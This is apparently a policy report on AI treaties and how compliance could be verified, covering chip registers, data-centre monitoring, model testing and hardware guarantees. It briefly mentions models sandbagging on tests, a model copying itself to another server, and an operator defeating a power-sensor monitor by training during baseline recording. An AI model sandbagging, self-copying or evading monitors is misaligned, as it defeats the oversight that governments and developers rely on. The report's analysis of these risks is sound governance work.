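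In the 1970s, South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme. Under heavy pressure from the United States, including threats to their alliance, it ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and gave up its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. The treaty gave Washington a clear standard to demand and inspectors to check it, but the threatened penalty came from an ally South Korea depended on for its defence. An AI treaty could draw on similar pressure against many countries, but neither the United States nor China depends on a protector in that way.

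### What great powers have given up

The treaties that did restrain great powers mostly left them other ways to get the same military result. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) found no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. This finding resembles Crootof's warning about weapons with unique capabilities, but it concerns major powers, the states that matter most for AI.

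The familiar arms treaties restricted weapons that states could do without. The United States gave up biological and chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their land-based medium-range missiles, but both could still put similar missiles on ships and aircraft. The START treaties reduced the number of long-range nuclear weapons, though each side kept more than enough to destroy the other. Even after Russia suspended the last of these treaties in 2023 and inspections had stopped, both governments said they would respect its limits, as neither had much to gain from a few hundred more warheads.

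The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a harder case, since missile defence had no substitute. But in 1972, neither side could build a defence that would stop a large attack, so each mostly gave up the hope of a working defence. Frontier AI, by contrast, already works, and governments expect it to improve.

The finding rests on only a handful of cases, and "ready substitute" is a flexible term. If great powers had agreed to stop developing a weapon, a sceptic could probably name another that served the same purpose. The precedents would also be a poorer guide if leaders came to fear losing control of AI itself.

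For now, the precedents support bans on particular uses of AI, where armies have alternatives, more than limits on its development. Emery-Xu and colleagues see a strong precedent for only one multilateral approach to powerful military technology, which combines non-proliferation with norms on use. The leading states keep the technology, stop others from getting it and accept some restraint in how they use it. The United States and China might like such a deal, but it would do little about accidents in their own laboratories, and the countries it excluded would resent it. It might also work less well than it did for nuclear weapons, because an AI model, unlike plutonium, can be stolen by copying it.

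Emery-Xu and colleagues consider two alternatives. States could accept verified restrictions on developing and using AI, which would address more of the risks, but some problems in checking compliance may have no technical solution. Or they could give one international body a monopoly on advanced AI, as many scholars and officials wanted for atomic energy in the 1940s. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring but might require states to give up more sovereignty. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too soon to say which of the three approaches is most feasible.

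## Whether strict duties keep participants away, and what brings them in

None of these approaches would achieve much unless the states with the most advanced AI took part. Negotiators often assume that every extra demand in a treaty drives some states away, which is partly why the Europeans softened the Council of Europe's AI convention. Evidence from other treaties only partly supports that assumption. Exact targets seem to put some governments off, but aid attracts them, and it is unclear whether clauses on monitoring and enforcement affect participation.

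### Ratifications of 211 environmental treaties

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested whether strict duties keep countries from joining treaties. They studied 211 environmental treaties and protocols open to any country, recording whether each had features such as numerical targets or an enforcement clause and how many countries had ratified it by 2006. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature changed the number of ratifications, after allowing for the treaty's age and subject.

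| Feature of the treaty | Change in ratifications | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical targets | −30% | −49% to −4% |
| Monitoring clause | +6% (not significant) | −22% to +43% |
| Enforcement clause | +6% (not significant) | −22% to +44% |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | +1% to +65% |
| Assistance to any member | +79% | +21% to +165% |
| Assistance to developing countries | +648% | +362% to +1,111% |

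The last column, calculated from the paper's standard errors, shows how uncertain the estimates are. An enforcement clause could reduce a treaty's membership by a fifth or add many members, so the lack of a statistically significant result doesn't mean enforcement has no effect on who joins.

In this model, numerical targets multiply the expected number of ratifications by 0.70, and general assistance multiplies it by 1.80. A treaty with both should therefore get 1.26 times as many ratifications as a treaty with neither (0.70 × 1.80). If a treaty with neither would attract 50 ratifications, adding targets would cut that to 35, and adding assistance as well would raise it to 63.

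That result depends on the assumption that assistance has the same proportional effect on every treaty, so it isn't direct evidence that aid makes up for the burden of targets. For assistance to developing countries, the same calculation gives 0.70 × 7.48, or about 5.2. The treaty would then get about 262 ratifications, more than there are countries.

The estimated effect of aid to developing countries is probably also so large partly because of which treaties offer it. Bernauer and colleagues point out that drafters are most likely to include aid when solving a problem requires both rich and poor countries, and such a treaty might have drawn many members without it. Still, the effect was stronger among the poorest countries, as one would expect if the aid did attract them.

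Dispute settlement is a less obvious attraction because it exposes a government to complaints. Only clauses that send disputes to an outside body, such as the International Court of Justice, had a significant effect on membership. Detailed procedures inside the treaty neither attracted nor deterred members.

### What the count leaves out

The result on enforcement may have little to do with strong penalties, so it supports a strict AI treaty less than it appears to. Bernauer and colleagues recorded whether a treaty had an enforcement clause, not whether the clause had any force. They concede that most such clauses may be nominal, and if so, governments had no reason to fear them. Their example of an enforcement body is the Kyoto Protocol's Subsidiary Body for Implementation, a committee that reviews progress and cannot punish anyone. A government that accepts a review committee might still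 refuse a treaty that lets other states cut off its supply of chips.

The study also misses refusals that happen during negotiations. If governments drop a tough penalty, or abandon the talks because of it, no treaty with that penalty enters the data. Bernauer and colleagues therefore think they probably underestimate how much exact targets deter states, and perhaps how much monitoring and enforcement do too.

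Numerical targets also measure precision rather than depth, so a treaty whose target every member already meets counts as having specific obligations.

The number of ratifications does not measure a treaty's effect, because a country that ratifies and changes nothing counts as much as one that closes half its coal plants. An AI treaty could lose 30 per cent of its ratifications without much harm if it kept the United States and China.

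### Different duties for different members

Gilligan (2004) argues in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that the fear of more members weakening duties often rests on models that tacitly assume every member must follow the same policy. Suppose members vote on a single pollution limit, and the majority settles on the level that the middle member prefers. If eleven states join, the limit is the one the sixth greenest prefers. If only the five greenest join, it is the one the third greenest prefers, which is stricter.

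Gilligan shows that the conflict between strict duties and wide participation disappears if each state can have its own limit. Suppose three states each emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant. Two would agree to cut 50 tonnes each, but the third will accept a cut of only 10. A common limit that all three can accept cuts emissions by 30 tonnes in total, while a treaty between the first two cuts them by 100. If the third joins that treaty with its own looser limit, the total cut is 110 tonnes, and the first two have no reason to relax their limits.

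Gilligan's model also makes a generous assumption, that if any invited state refuses, the whole deal falls through and talks start again. No state can therefore stay out and benefit from the others' efforts. In Barrett's five-country example, a country gained by leaving because the remaining members carried on without it. A rule on entry into force like the Montreal Protocol's would bring AI talks closer to Gilligan's model, but any state whose ratification was essential could then hold up the treaty.

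Different duties for different states would suit an agreement on testing. The United States and China would test frontier models, countries that make chips would report who buys them, and countries with large data centres would register them. A state with none of these industries might promise only not to shelter companies avoiding the rules.

This approach works less well for a cap on training. If one member could train models with ten times as much computing power as the rest, developers would move there. The United States and China would each object if the other had a looser cap. Unequal duties can also keep an important country out of a treaty, as Kyoto's helped to keep out the United States.

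Gilligan accepts that some agreements need a single policy, and gives two European examples. When the European Community adopted a common external tariff, some members had to raise their tariffs on frozen chicken, and the United States retaliated in the so-called Chicken War. The single currency required a single monetary policy, so governments set strict entry conditions and discussed letting a core group go first.

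Tailoring duties also takes more work. Thompson and Verdier argue in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that a uniform treaty wastes incentives because it offers every state the same terms, however burdensome compliance would be for that state. Separate deals avoid this waste, but states have to negotiate each one. Three or four classes of member might be enough for an AI treaty, though governments would then argue about which states belong in each class.

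### Large organisations and the power to block

A treaty that works well with many members at the start may still weaken as more join. Bearce and colleagues found that the GATT, with ten members in 1948, raised trade between any two of them by about 20 per cent, but by the mid-1960s, when it had around 60, its effect was no longer statistically significant. The WTO raised trade by nearly 50 per cent in 1995, with 98 members, but had no clear effect by 2005, with about 148.

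They blame consensus, the practice of deciding only when no member objects. If each member had a 2 per cent chance of blocking a proposal, a group of ten would pass 82 per cent of proposals and a group of 148 only 5 per cent. Under the GATT, members could block both new rules and rulings this way.

A second method, which includes pairs of countries that did not trade, still shows the WTO's effect declining as the organisation grew, but the GATT appears ineffective at every size. Both organisations grew in most years, so anything else that gradually weakened them could look like an effect of size. For example, governments made some of the easiest tariff cuts first.

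Studies of other economic agreements disagree about whether having more members limits the depth of cooperation. Slapin and Gray (2014), in *Depth, ambition and width in regional economic organizations*, used a survey of experts and found no relationship between the number of members and depth. Larger organisations did have more ambitious goals, which may make them look less successful. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that size limits depth in a group's first trade deal, because the states' preferences differ, but not in follow-up deals. An AI agreement would be a first deal among states with very different preferences.

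Drafters may be able to get states to join without offering each one a veto. Bernauer and colleagues found that environmental treaties with unanimous voting attracted no more ratifications than others. But that finding is an average across many countries. Uruguay might join without a veto, while the United States and China would probably insist on one over rules for their own developers.

### Whose consent an AI agreement needs

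A government may be essential to one AI duty and almost irrelevant to another. The same is true of companies and campaigners, who cannot ratify a treaty but can affect whether it works.

| Group | What it can block | What it can supply |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Rules for most frontier developers | Regulators with authority over those developers, and large markets |
| Places that make chips or chipmaking tools | A reliable register of chips, and limits on their sale | Sales records, and the power to cut off buyers |
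| Countries with large data centres | A full count of computing power | Sites, electricity and money |
| Other states | UN decisions that need their votes, and controls on smuggling | Markets, votes and wider acceptance |
| AI companies | Access to evidence, and sometimes ratification, through lobbying | Models to test, technical knowledge and early warnings |
| Civil society | Public support for a treaty | Scrutiny, and pressure on governments to comply |

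The chip supply chain gives a few places unusual influence. In 2024, the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, according to *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024). Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it could not join an ordinary UN treaty. However, it joined the WTO in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", and an AI agreement could use a similar arrangement if China accepted it.

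Countries without frontier developers can gain influence by hosting data centres. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that the United States keep building secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. It also recommended safeguards to stop the two countries from overtaking the United States in computing power. Gulf governments that accept such conditions from Washington might also accept inspections under a treaty, particularly if they need American chips.

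Companies' consent has no legal force, but regulators need their cooperation because only a developer knows exactly how it trained a model. This dependence gives companies a chance to weaken the rules. Governments can reduce this risk by giving other groups formal power. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable wood, divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal votes, so businesses alone cannot decide what counts as sustainable.

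### Certifying countries instead of companies

If important states hesitate to join, members can make staying out less attractive. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose to do this by limiting trade with countries that fail to regulate AI properly. Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft. The plan has six steps, the last of them optional:

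1. A new International AI Organization sets minimum standards, with advice from regulators, companies and researchers.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law. For example, it might license projects that train models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The organisation audits the state's rules and its ability to enforce them. A state without a capable regulator can ask the organisation to monitor its companies.
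4. If the state passes, the organisation certifies it.
5. Certified states refuse products that rely on AI from uncertified states. They also stop selling chips and other AI inputs to those states.
6. In the stricter version, a state must adopt these trade bans to keep its own certificate.

The sixth step addresses a common weakness of enforcement, which is that each government usually wants someone else to take on the burden of punishing a violator. Under this step, every member's law already contains the punishment, so a government that wants to spare a friend must change that law and risk losing its own certificate.

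How well this works depends on who joins first. Suppose a country sells AI services worth 20 a year abroad and gains 5 a year from loose rules. If certified countries buy a tenth of its exports, it loses only 2 by staying out. If they buy half, it loses 10 and has good reason to join. A few large markets could therefore draw in many smaller countries. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a key market could also lead others to leave.

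Civil aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and the United States can bar a country's airlines if the country falls short of ICAO's standards. Audits can also lead to help. After a 2016 audit in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train people, and the country resolved a serious safety concern.

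In finance, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. The share of countries that comply with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. But Trager and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can easily tell how much money laundering this prevented.

An import ban would be harder to apply to AI than to airlines. Airport officials can tell which airline owns a plane, but customs officers cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a brake. A ban on every product that AI helped to create could soon cover most of world trade, so members would probably have to limit it to AI services and a few sensitive goods. Limits on chip exports look more practical because chips are physical and come from few suppliers.

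The plan tries to protect trade secrets by leaving inspections of companies to their own governments. This should make it easier for the United States and China to join, but each country would judge its own companies, a weakness the plan shares with the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. A government could pass an audit with good laws and well-trained staff, then quietly treat its leading developer leniently. The plan also leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

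### Chips in exchange for safety rules

O'Keefe, who once worked at OpenAI, puts more weight on rewards. The name "Chips for Peace" recalls President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, which offered to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy while controlling its dangers. Members of the AI version would make three commitments:

- They would regulate their own frontier developers to prevent catastrophes. A model without dangerous capabilities would be outside the agreement.
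- The countries that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South.
- Members would stop outsiders from acquiring high-risk AI, through export controls on chips and cloud computing and better protection against theft.

A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software. Each commitment is supposed to make the others easier to accept, with the benefits compensating members for the cost of regulation and the export controls stopping outsiders from undercutting them. The Montreal Protocol combined a fund with trade restrictions for similar reasons.

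The form of the benefits matters as much as their value. O'Keefe worries that a country could leave the agreement and keep the chips or model weights it had received. Members could avoid much of this problem by offering remote access to computers and models in another member's data centre, because the host could switch that access off. But recipients might prefer to own the chips so that they can't be cut off.

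The threat of expulsion would be much weaker against the countries that matter most. The United States designs the leading AI chips and would be hard to cut off. China already faces American export controls and is building its own chip industry. O'Keefe acknowledges that Chinese success in chipmaking could reduce the plan's leverage, and leaves open whether China could join. Another difficulty is that governments may be too lenient with their leading companies, or may develop frontier AI themselves.

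O'Keefe compares AI chips to highly enriched uranium but admits the comparison is imperfect, because chips have far more peaceful uses. Denying a country that uranium takes away little that it needs, whereas its hospitals and businesses could fall behind without AI chips. Withholding chips is therefore a stronger penalty, but also much harder to justify.

### Trade measures in 647 environmental agreements

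The best large study of whether trade pressure attracts members is *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, which covers 647 agreements from 1945 to 2015. It sorts their trade clauses into 28 types that restrict trade and 20 that make it easier, then counts the countries that joined each agreement after it took effect. Each additional restrictive clause was associated with about 15 per cent more of these later members. Clauses that made trade easier had no clear effect.

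States may join an agreement because their companies lose sales while outside it and press for membership. For example, members of the international convention on Atlantic tuna restricted imports of tuna caught by ships from certain non-member countries. Shipowners then lobbied their governments, and countries including Belize, Honduras and Panama reformed their fishing practices and joined.

However, only 23 of the 647 agreements regulate imports from non-members, and only 32 regulate exports to them. The main measure of trade restriction also includes limits on extracting natural resources, which 618 of the agreements contain. The study is therefore weak evidence about the kind of penalty that Trager and colleagues propose. The estimated effect also falls by more than half once the analysis accounts for the number of founding members.

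The study also found, just as importantly for AI, that agreements with a funding mechanism drew about two and a half times as many late members as those without one. Agreements with a compliance or enforcement mechanism drew neither more nor fewer than those without one. Both results fit what Bernauer and colleagues found. Agreements that gave developing countries special treatment drew about twice as many late members as those that didn't, though the evidence for that is weaker.

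Agreements that the United States joined at the start attracted nearly five times as many late members as the rest. American membership may have encouraged other countries to join, but the United States may also have chosen agreements with wide appeal. Many of the agreements it didn't join at the start were regional deals that few countries had reason to join.

### Exclusion, retaliation and legitimacy

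Countries that lose access to chips may turn to a rival supplier instead of accepting the rules. O'Keefe expects China to offer technology with fewer conditions, so the benefits of membership would have to compete with that offer. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that American companies could lose major foreign markets if controls are tight, while loose controls would allow large-scale smuggling to China. It suggested using chips to strike deals with countries not firmly on either side.

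Powerful outsiders can also retaliate. In 2012, the EU began charging airlines for carbon emissions from flights to and from Europe. China told its airlines not to take part without permission, and Airbus said Beijing was holding up orders for its planes. The United States and India also objected. In 2013, the EU exempted flights to and from other continents. In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls, China responded by banning exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips.

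Trager and colleagues think the trade restrictions they propose could be legal under WTO rules, which allow exceptions to protect life and national security. A panel might ask how important the goal is, how much the restrictions contribute to it, how badly they affect trade, and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. Members would have a better defence if they applied a shared international standard equally to friends and rivals. But even a strong legal case would not stop China from holding back metals or aircraft orders while the dispute continued.

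The remaining objection is that a small club would write the rules for everyone else, and a country that had no say in the standards may see certification as a way to protect American companies. Yet a few allies could agree on standards quickly and trust each other with sensitive information, and the large review of past treaties found that small groups did better. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving some board seats for the most advanced AI states, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, while also giving other countries a say. The reserved seats would pass to other countries as they caught up.

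Representation will not satisfy a government that mainly wants affordable computing power. O'Keefe would therefore let the countries receiving benefits lead in deciding what to ask for. Their options would include cheaper access to models, help adapting them to local needs, and cash.

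## Which AI duties can be verified

States join an agreement for what they get in return, such as a supply of chips or a rival's restraint, so they need to know whether the other members are complying. Some duties are much easier for other states to check than others, even if the agreement words them equally strictly. Anyone can examine an AI model that a company has released, but a forbidden experiment may leave no trace outside the laboratory that ran it.

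### From a goal to a checkable claim

No inspector can confirm that a country is "developing AI safely", so negotiators have to turn that goal into a rule, and the rule into a claim about particular machines, records or people that evidence could disprove. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a firm that builds verification hardware, lists examples of such claims, including that a set of chips is only running finished models, not training new ones, and that the model a company uses for its own research is the one that passed agreed tests.

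Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, work through the steps for a limit on training:

1. Inspectors count the declared chips and install cameras so that nobody can move them unseen.
2. They set aside sites too small to matter.
3. Each remaining site keeps a log of what its chips did. A verifier checks samples, for example by running the same work again and comparing the results.
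4. The operator shows that the unexplained chip time is too short for a forbidden training run.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100 chips and the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP per run. At full speed, a run of that size takes about 2.8 million chip-hours, and the site has 7.2 million in a 30-day month. If the operator can prove how it used 90 per cent of them, the other 720,000 are too few for a forbidden run. But the unexplained chip-hours from four months would be enough, and so would those from one month at four such sites working together. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, the operator would have to account for more than 96 per cent of its chip-hours to rule out a forbidden run within a single month.

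It is easier to prove that something happened than that it didn't. A developer can show that it ran a test by producing the results, but a government that wants to show that nobody in the country trained a banned model has to account for every computer that could have trained one.

By the compliance condition, a duty that nobody can check deters almost no cheating. It also leaves honest states unable to show that they are complying. Wagman (2026) writes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is constrained too. Between rivals, duties that can't be checked mostly restrain governments that would have held back anyway. Such duties can still do some good between allies, or where states have their own reasons to comply, as with human control of nuclear launches.

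### The Oxford ranking

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a University of Oxford report, rates how well states could verify different kinds of agreement.

| Agreement | If adopted today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Verifiable | Verifiable |
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share AI chips | Verifiable, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
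| Regulate what data centres compute | Not verifiable | Verifiable |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | Not verifiable | Maybe |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

States can already verify agreements to share or pool things, but not most agreements to restrain themselves. Preparation could improve verification most for rules on data centres. Rules on weapons would still be hard to verify after five years of preparation, because weapons move around and armies keep the weapons' workings secret.

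Harack and colleagues deliberately make four pessimistic assumptions: developers can spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, rapid improvements in algorithms may let a given amount of computing power achieve much more, armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover that work. A plan that works under these assumptions should also work in easier conditions. Their forecast is hopeful about politics, though, because it assumes that the main governments will make a serious effort. It is also the researchers' judgement, and nobody has yet tested such a system at scale.

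Their main proposal relies on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short code computed from a piece of data that lets anyone confirm later that the data has not changed, without revealing the data itself. Devices in each data centre would produce commitments for the work done there. To check that work, the operator would send the original data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides had helped to build and guard. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the commitments, test it against the treaty's rules and release only the result. Lawfare explains that this kind of computing lets a state prove that the right program ran on the right data without revealing the secrets of either to its rival.

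Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install the recording devices within several months of focused work. New monitoring functions on AI chips themselves would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design new chips and customers would have to replace the old ones. The whole system might work within a few years, although its cost and difficulty at full scale are still uncertain.

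### Which methods exist now

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, a group of Chinese and Western researchers distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treat the three as complementary (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The first presumably includes inspections and audits, the second cryptographic demonstrations, and the third monitoring equipment in data centres. The researchers are more guarded than the Oxford report, saying that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing, as well as talks with officials and industry. They also consider how the two countries could develop these methods in ways that both trust, which matters because Beijing is unlikely to rely on a device that only Americans designed.

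Inspectors are available today, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that without special tools, a person in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about what it is computing. Many of those tools are still in development.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and chip counts | Where declared chips are, and whether they are switched on | Usable now, given access |
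| Satellite images | Large data centres | Usable now, mostly for sites above 10 megawatts |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost anything, though not reliably | Usable now |
| Confidential computing (chip features that run code on data without exposing it) | Which code ran on which data | On recent Nvidia chips, for less sensitive work |
| Traffic recorders, with samples of work run again | What a group of chips did | Pilot on one rack of chips |
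| Sensors on a chip's power supply | Whether a chip is doing something undeclared | Laboratory tests |
| Neutral data centre | Whether secret code or models broke a rule | Proposal |
| New monitoring functions on AI chips | What each chip did, or may do | Years away |

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. According to the letter, these tools do not exist today. Companies and countries that fear being overtaken could hardly slow down together without verification, though the letter doesn't mention it by name.

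Amodo is building the pilot in the table, which records a rack's network traffic and reruns samples of the rack's work. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. But *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, concluded on 1 December that the tools were not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites until better tools allowed the centres to run again.

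### Reporting incidents

Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the alerts Washington and Beijing discussed in September would cover AI incidents that threaten national security. When an incident harms someone outside the AI company, the victim can supply evidence. For example, Hugging Face could have reported the July attack on it even if OpenAI had said nothing.

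Finding out how an incident happened is harder. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR used $400,000 worth of AI tokens (the units in which companies bill for model use) to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI paid for them. A foreign inspector would need similar access to the company's systems, preferably without relying on the company for funding.

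Incidents that harm no one outside the developer would be the easiest for states to miss. Suppose a model copies itself to another of its developer's servers and staff shut it down an hour later. They might record it as a software bug, or the company might not tell its own government. A state can report only the incidents it knows about, so the treaty should also require states to make companies report to them. If a state failed to report an incident, other members might not find out until a leak years later. But a government usually gains little from silence beyond avoiding embarrassment, so even a modest chance of exposure may deter it. The deterrent is weaker if the incident revealed a valuable capability or an intelligence operation.

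An incident report could tell a rival what an unreleased model can do, or describe a software flaw that the rival could exploit. Drafters can reduce this risk by limiting the first alert to what happened, who is affected and whether the danger continues. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* leaves fuller discussion to a separate consultation and review process after the incident. It would include technical officials and industry representatives in the dialogue.

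### Testing before release

Since a model's release is public, other states mainly need evidence that the developer tested it properly first. The developer could file its test results with a national authority, along with a digital fingerprint of the model, which is a code that changes if anyone alters it. If the company publishes the model's weights, foreign experts can compute the fingerprint and repeat the tests. If customers can use the model only through the company's servers, the experts can still question it, but they cannot tell which version is answering. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, warns that developers' own reports do not replace outside oversight.

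Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties with testing AI models: testing the right model, keeping both sides' information secure, and making sure the test is effective. Confidential computing could help with the first two. It would confirm that the tested model was the one in use, and it would run only code that both sides had approved, without giving either side the other's data. But today's chips may not be secure enough to withstand a determined state.

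The third difficulty is partly scientific, because a model may deliberately do badly on a test (known as sandbagging) and a developer may fail to test for what matters. A company could also comply fully while using a dangerous model internally without releasing it.

The developer wants to protect its model weights, and the testers want to protect their questions, which may be dangerous in themselves and lose their value if the developer trains a model on them. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong calls for scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to develop independent checks that do not expose weights or trade secrets. For now, the home regulator could see everything, while other states learn which tests the developer ran, when, and on which fingerprint. Each country would still judge its own companies, but other states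 could at least tell if a developer had skipped a test.

### Staying under a training limit

To verify a limit on AI training, states have to check that known data centres obey it and that there are no hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider known sites the easier problem, because inspectors who can't tell what the chips are doing can have the power cut off. They also think states can track new chips, since so few companies make them. Verification is weakest for hidden sites built with existing chips. Their analysis covers specialised AI chips but not gaming chips, which could offer another way around the limit.

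A data centre with about 10,000 H100s uses 10 megawatts of power and needs large cooling equipment that is unusual on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software for analysing satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Other states can't rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government actively conceals it. Sales records help, but researchers have traced fewer than 16 million of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would still leave around a million unaccounted for.

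How much this matters depends on the limit. The times below are calculated for chips running at full speed, and real training runs usually take at least twice as long.

| Training limit | 1,000 hidden H100s | 10,000 hidden H100s | 100,000 hidden H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 12 days | 1 day | 3 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 4 months | 12 days | 1 day |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3 years | 4 months | 12 days |
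| 10²⁷ FLOP | 32 years | 3 years | 4 months |

The four treaty proposals with training limits that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set those limits between 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's) and 10²⁷ FLOP. A site that satellites would probably miss could exceed the lowest limit in a few weeks but would need decades to exceed the highest. A low limit is therefore much easier to break undetected, though each breach may be less decisive.

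At known sites, outside sensors may eventually detect forbidden training without access to the operator's code. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip. The detection software had learned only from readings of permitted work, yet it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. During a day of testing, it also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within a few seconds.

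The experiment, which used one chip and a very small model, exposed a serious weakness. The software needs a recording of honest work for comparison, and an operator could secretly train a model while inspectors make that recording. Adding 90 seconds of training to one part of the recording, which was about 28 minutes long, completely hid one kind of disguised training later, without setting off any alarms.

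Another approach is to record all the data entering and leaving a group of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device for this that both sides could trust, but the device is still a schematic design.

Inspectors who read logs or rerun computations could learn a company's training methods, its data and its customers' business. Power sensors are appealing largely because they reveal much less. Military data centres will be the hardest to open to inspectors, so Harack and colleagues advise governments to start keeping AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment now.

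### Avoiding a line of research

To check compliance with a research ban, inspectors could review publications, hiring and computer logs, and interview scientists. These checks would miss an idea that a researcher tests quietly on a few chips. AI companies also do so much legitimate research that a banned project could look much like a permitted one.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a less ambitious duty that is easier to check. Companies would log all their computing by purpose and publish the share used to make AI more capable. In their example, slowing development cuts that share from 66 to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent then goes to serving customers. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic audit, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

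That might be enough to slow a whole industry, but it would be poor evidence that nobody is pursuing a particular idea. A company with 100,000 chips that could hide 6 per cent of its computing would have 6,000 chips for secret work. By the estimate Scher cites, many important innovations needed far fewer. Researchers could also describe work that makes AI more capable as safety research, and sometimes it would be both.

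An inspector who understood a laboratory's research well enough to recognise a banned project would also learn its most valuable unpublished ideas. Whistleblowers expose fewer secrets because they can report one project without revealing the others. However, they face the greatest danger in authoritarian countries, where other governments would most need their reports.

### Guarantees built into chips

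Some of these problems would be smaller if hardware enforced the treaty. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Onni Aarne and James Petrie describe putting a second processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the device if anyone tampers with it. The second processor would monitor the chip's work. Depending on the agreement, it could prove to other states that the chip had followed the rules, or block forbidden work.

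Rivals would first have to trust the device. Many cryptographers suspect that the US National Security Agency planted a weakness in a random number generator that became an American standard, and China would expect a similar weakness in this device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two sides could design the device together and justify every choice. Alternatively, each side could supply its own guard processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. As an example, Aarne and Petrie say this duplication might raise the overhead from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost.

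Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose thorough tests of about one finished device in 1,000, along with other checks. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, these tests would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. The chance is over 99 per cent for 5,000 devices but under 10 per cent for 100. The tests are therefore better at stopping a large secret training run, which needs many chips, than at stopping the theft of a powerful model, which might need only one.

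Even perfect devices would not control the millions of chips that companies already own, so states would still need a register and a way to find hidden sites. Harack and colleagues doubt that the AI chips themselves could gain new functions quickly, partly because Nvidia and Huawei might have to take part, and partly because nobody can fully examine a finished advanced chip without destroying it. A separate guard processor avoids some of these problems. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

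The political objection may be harder to overcome. A device that can block forbidden training can also block permitted work. If one state gained control of a rival's devices, it could shut down much of that rival's economy.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

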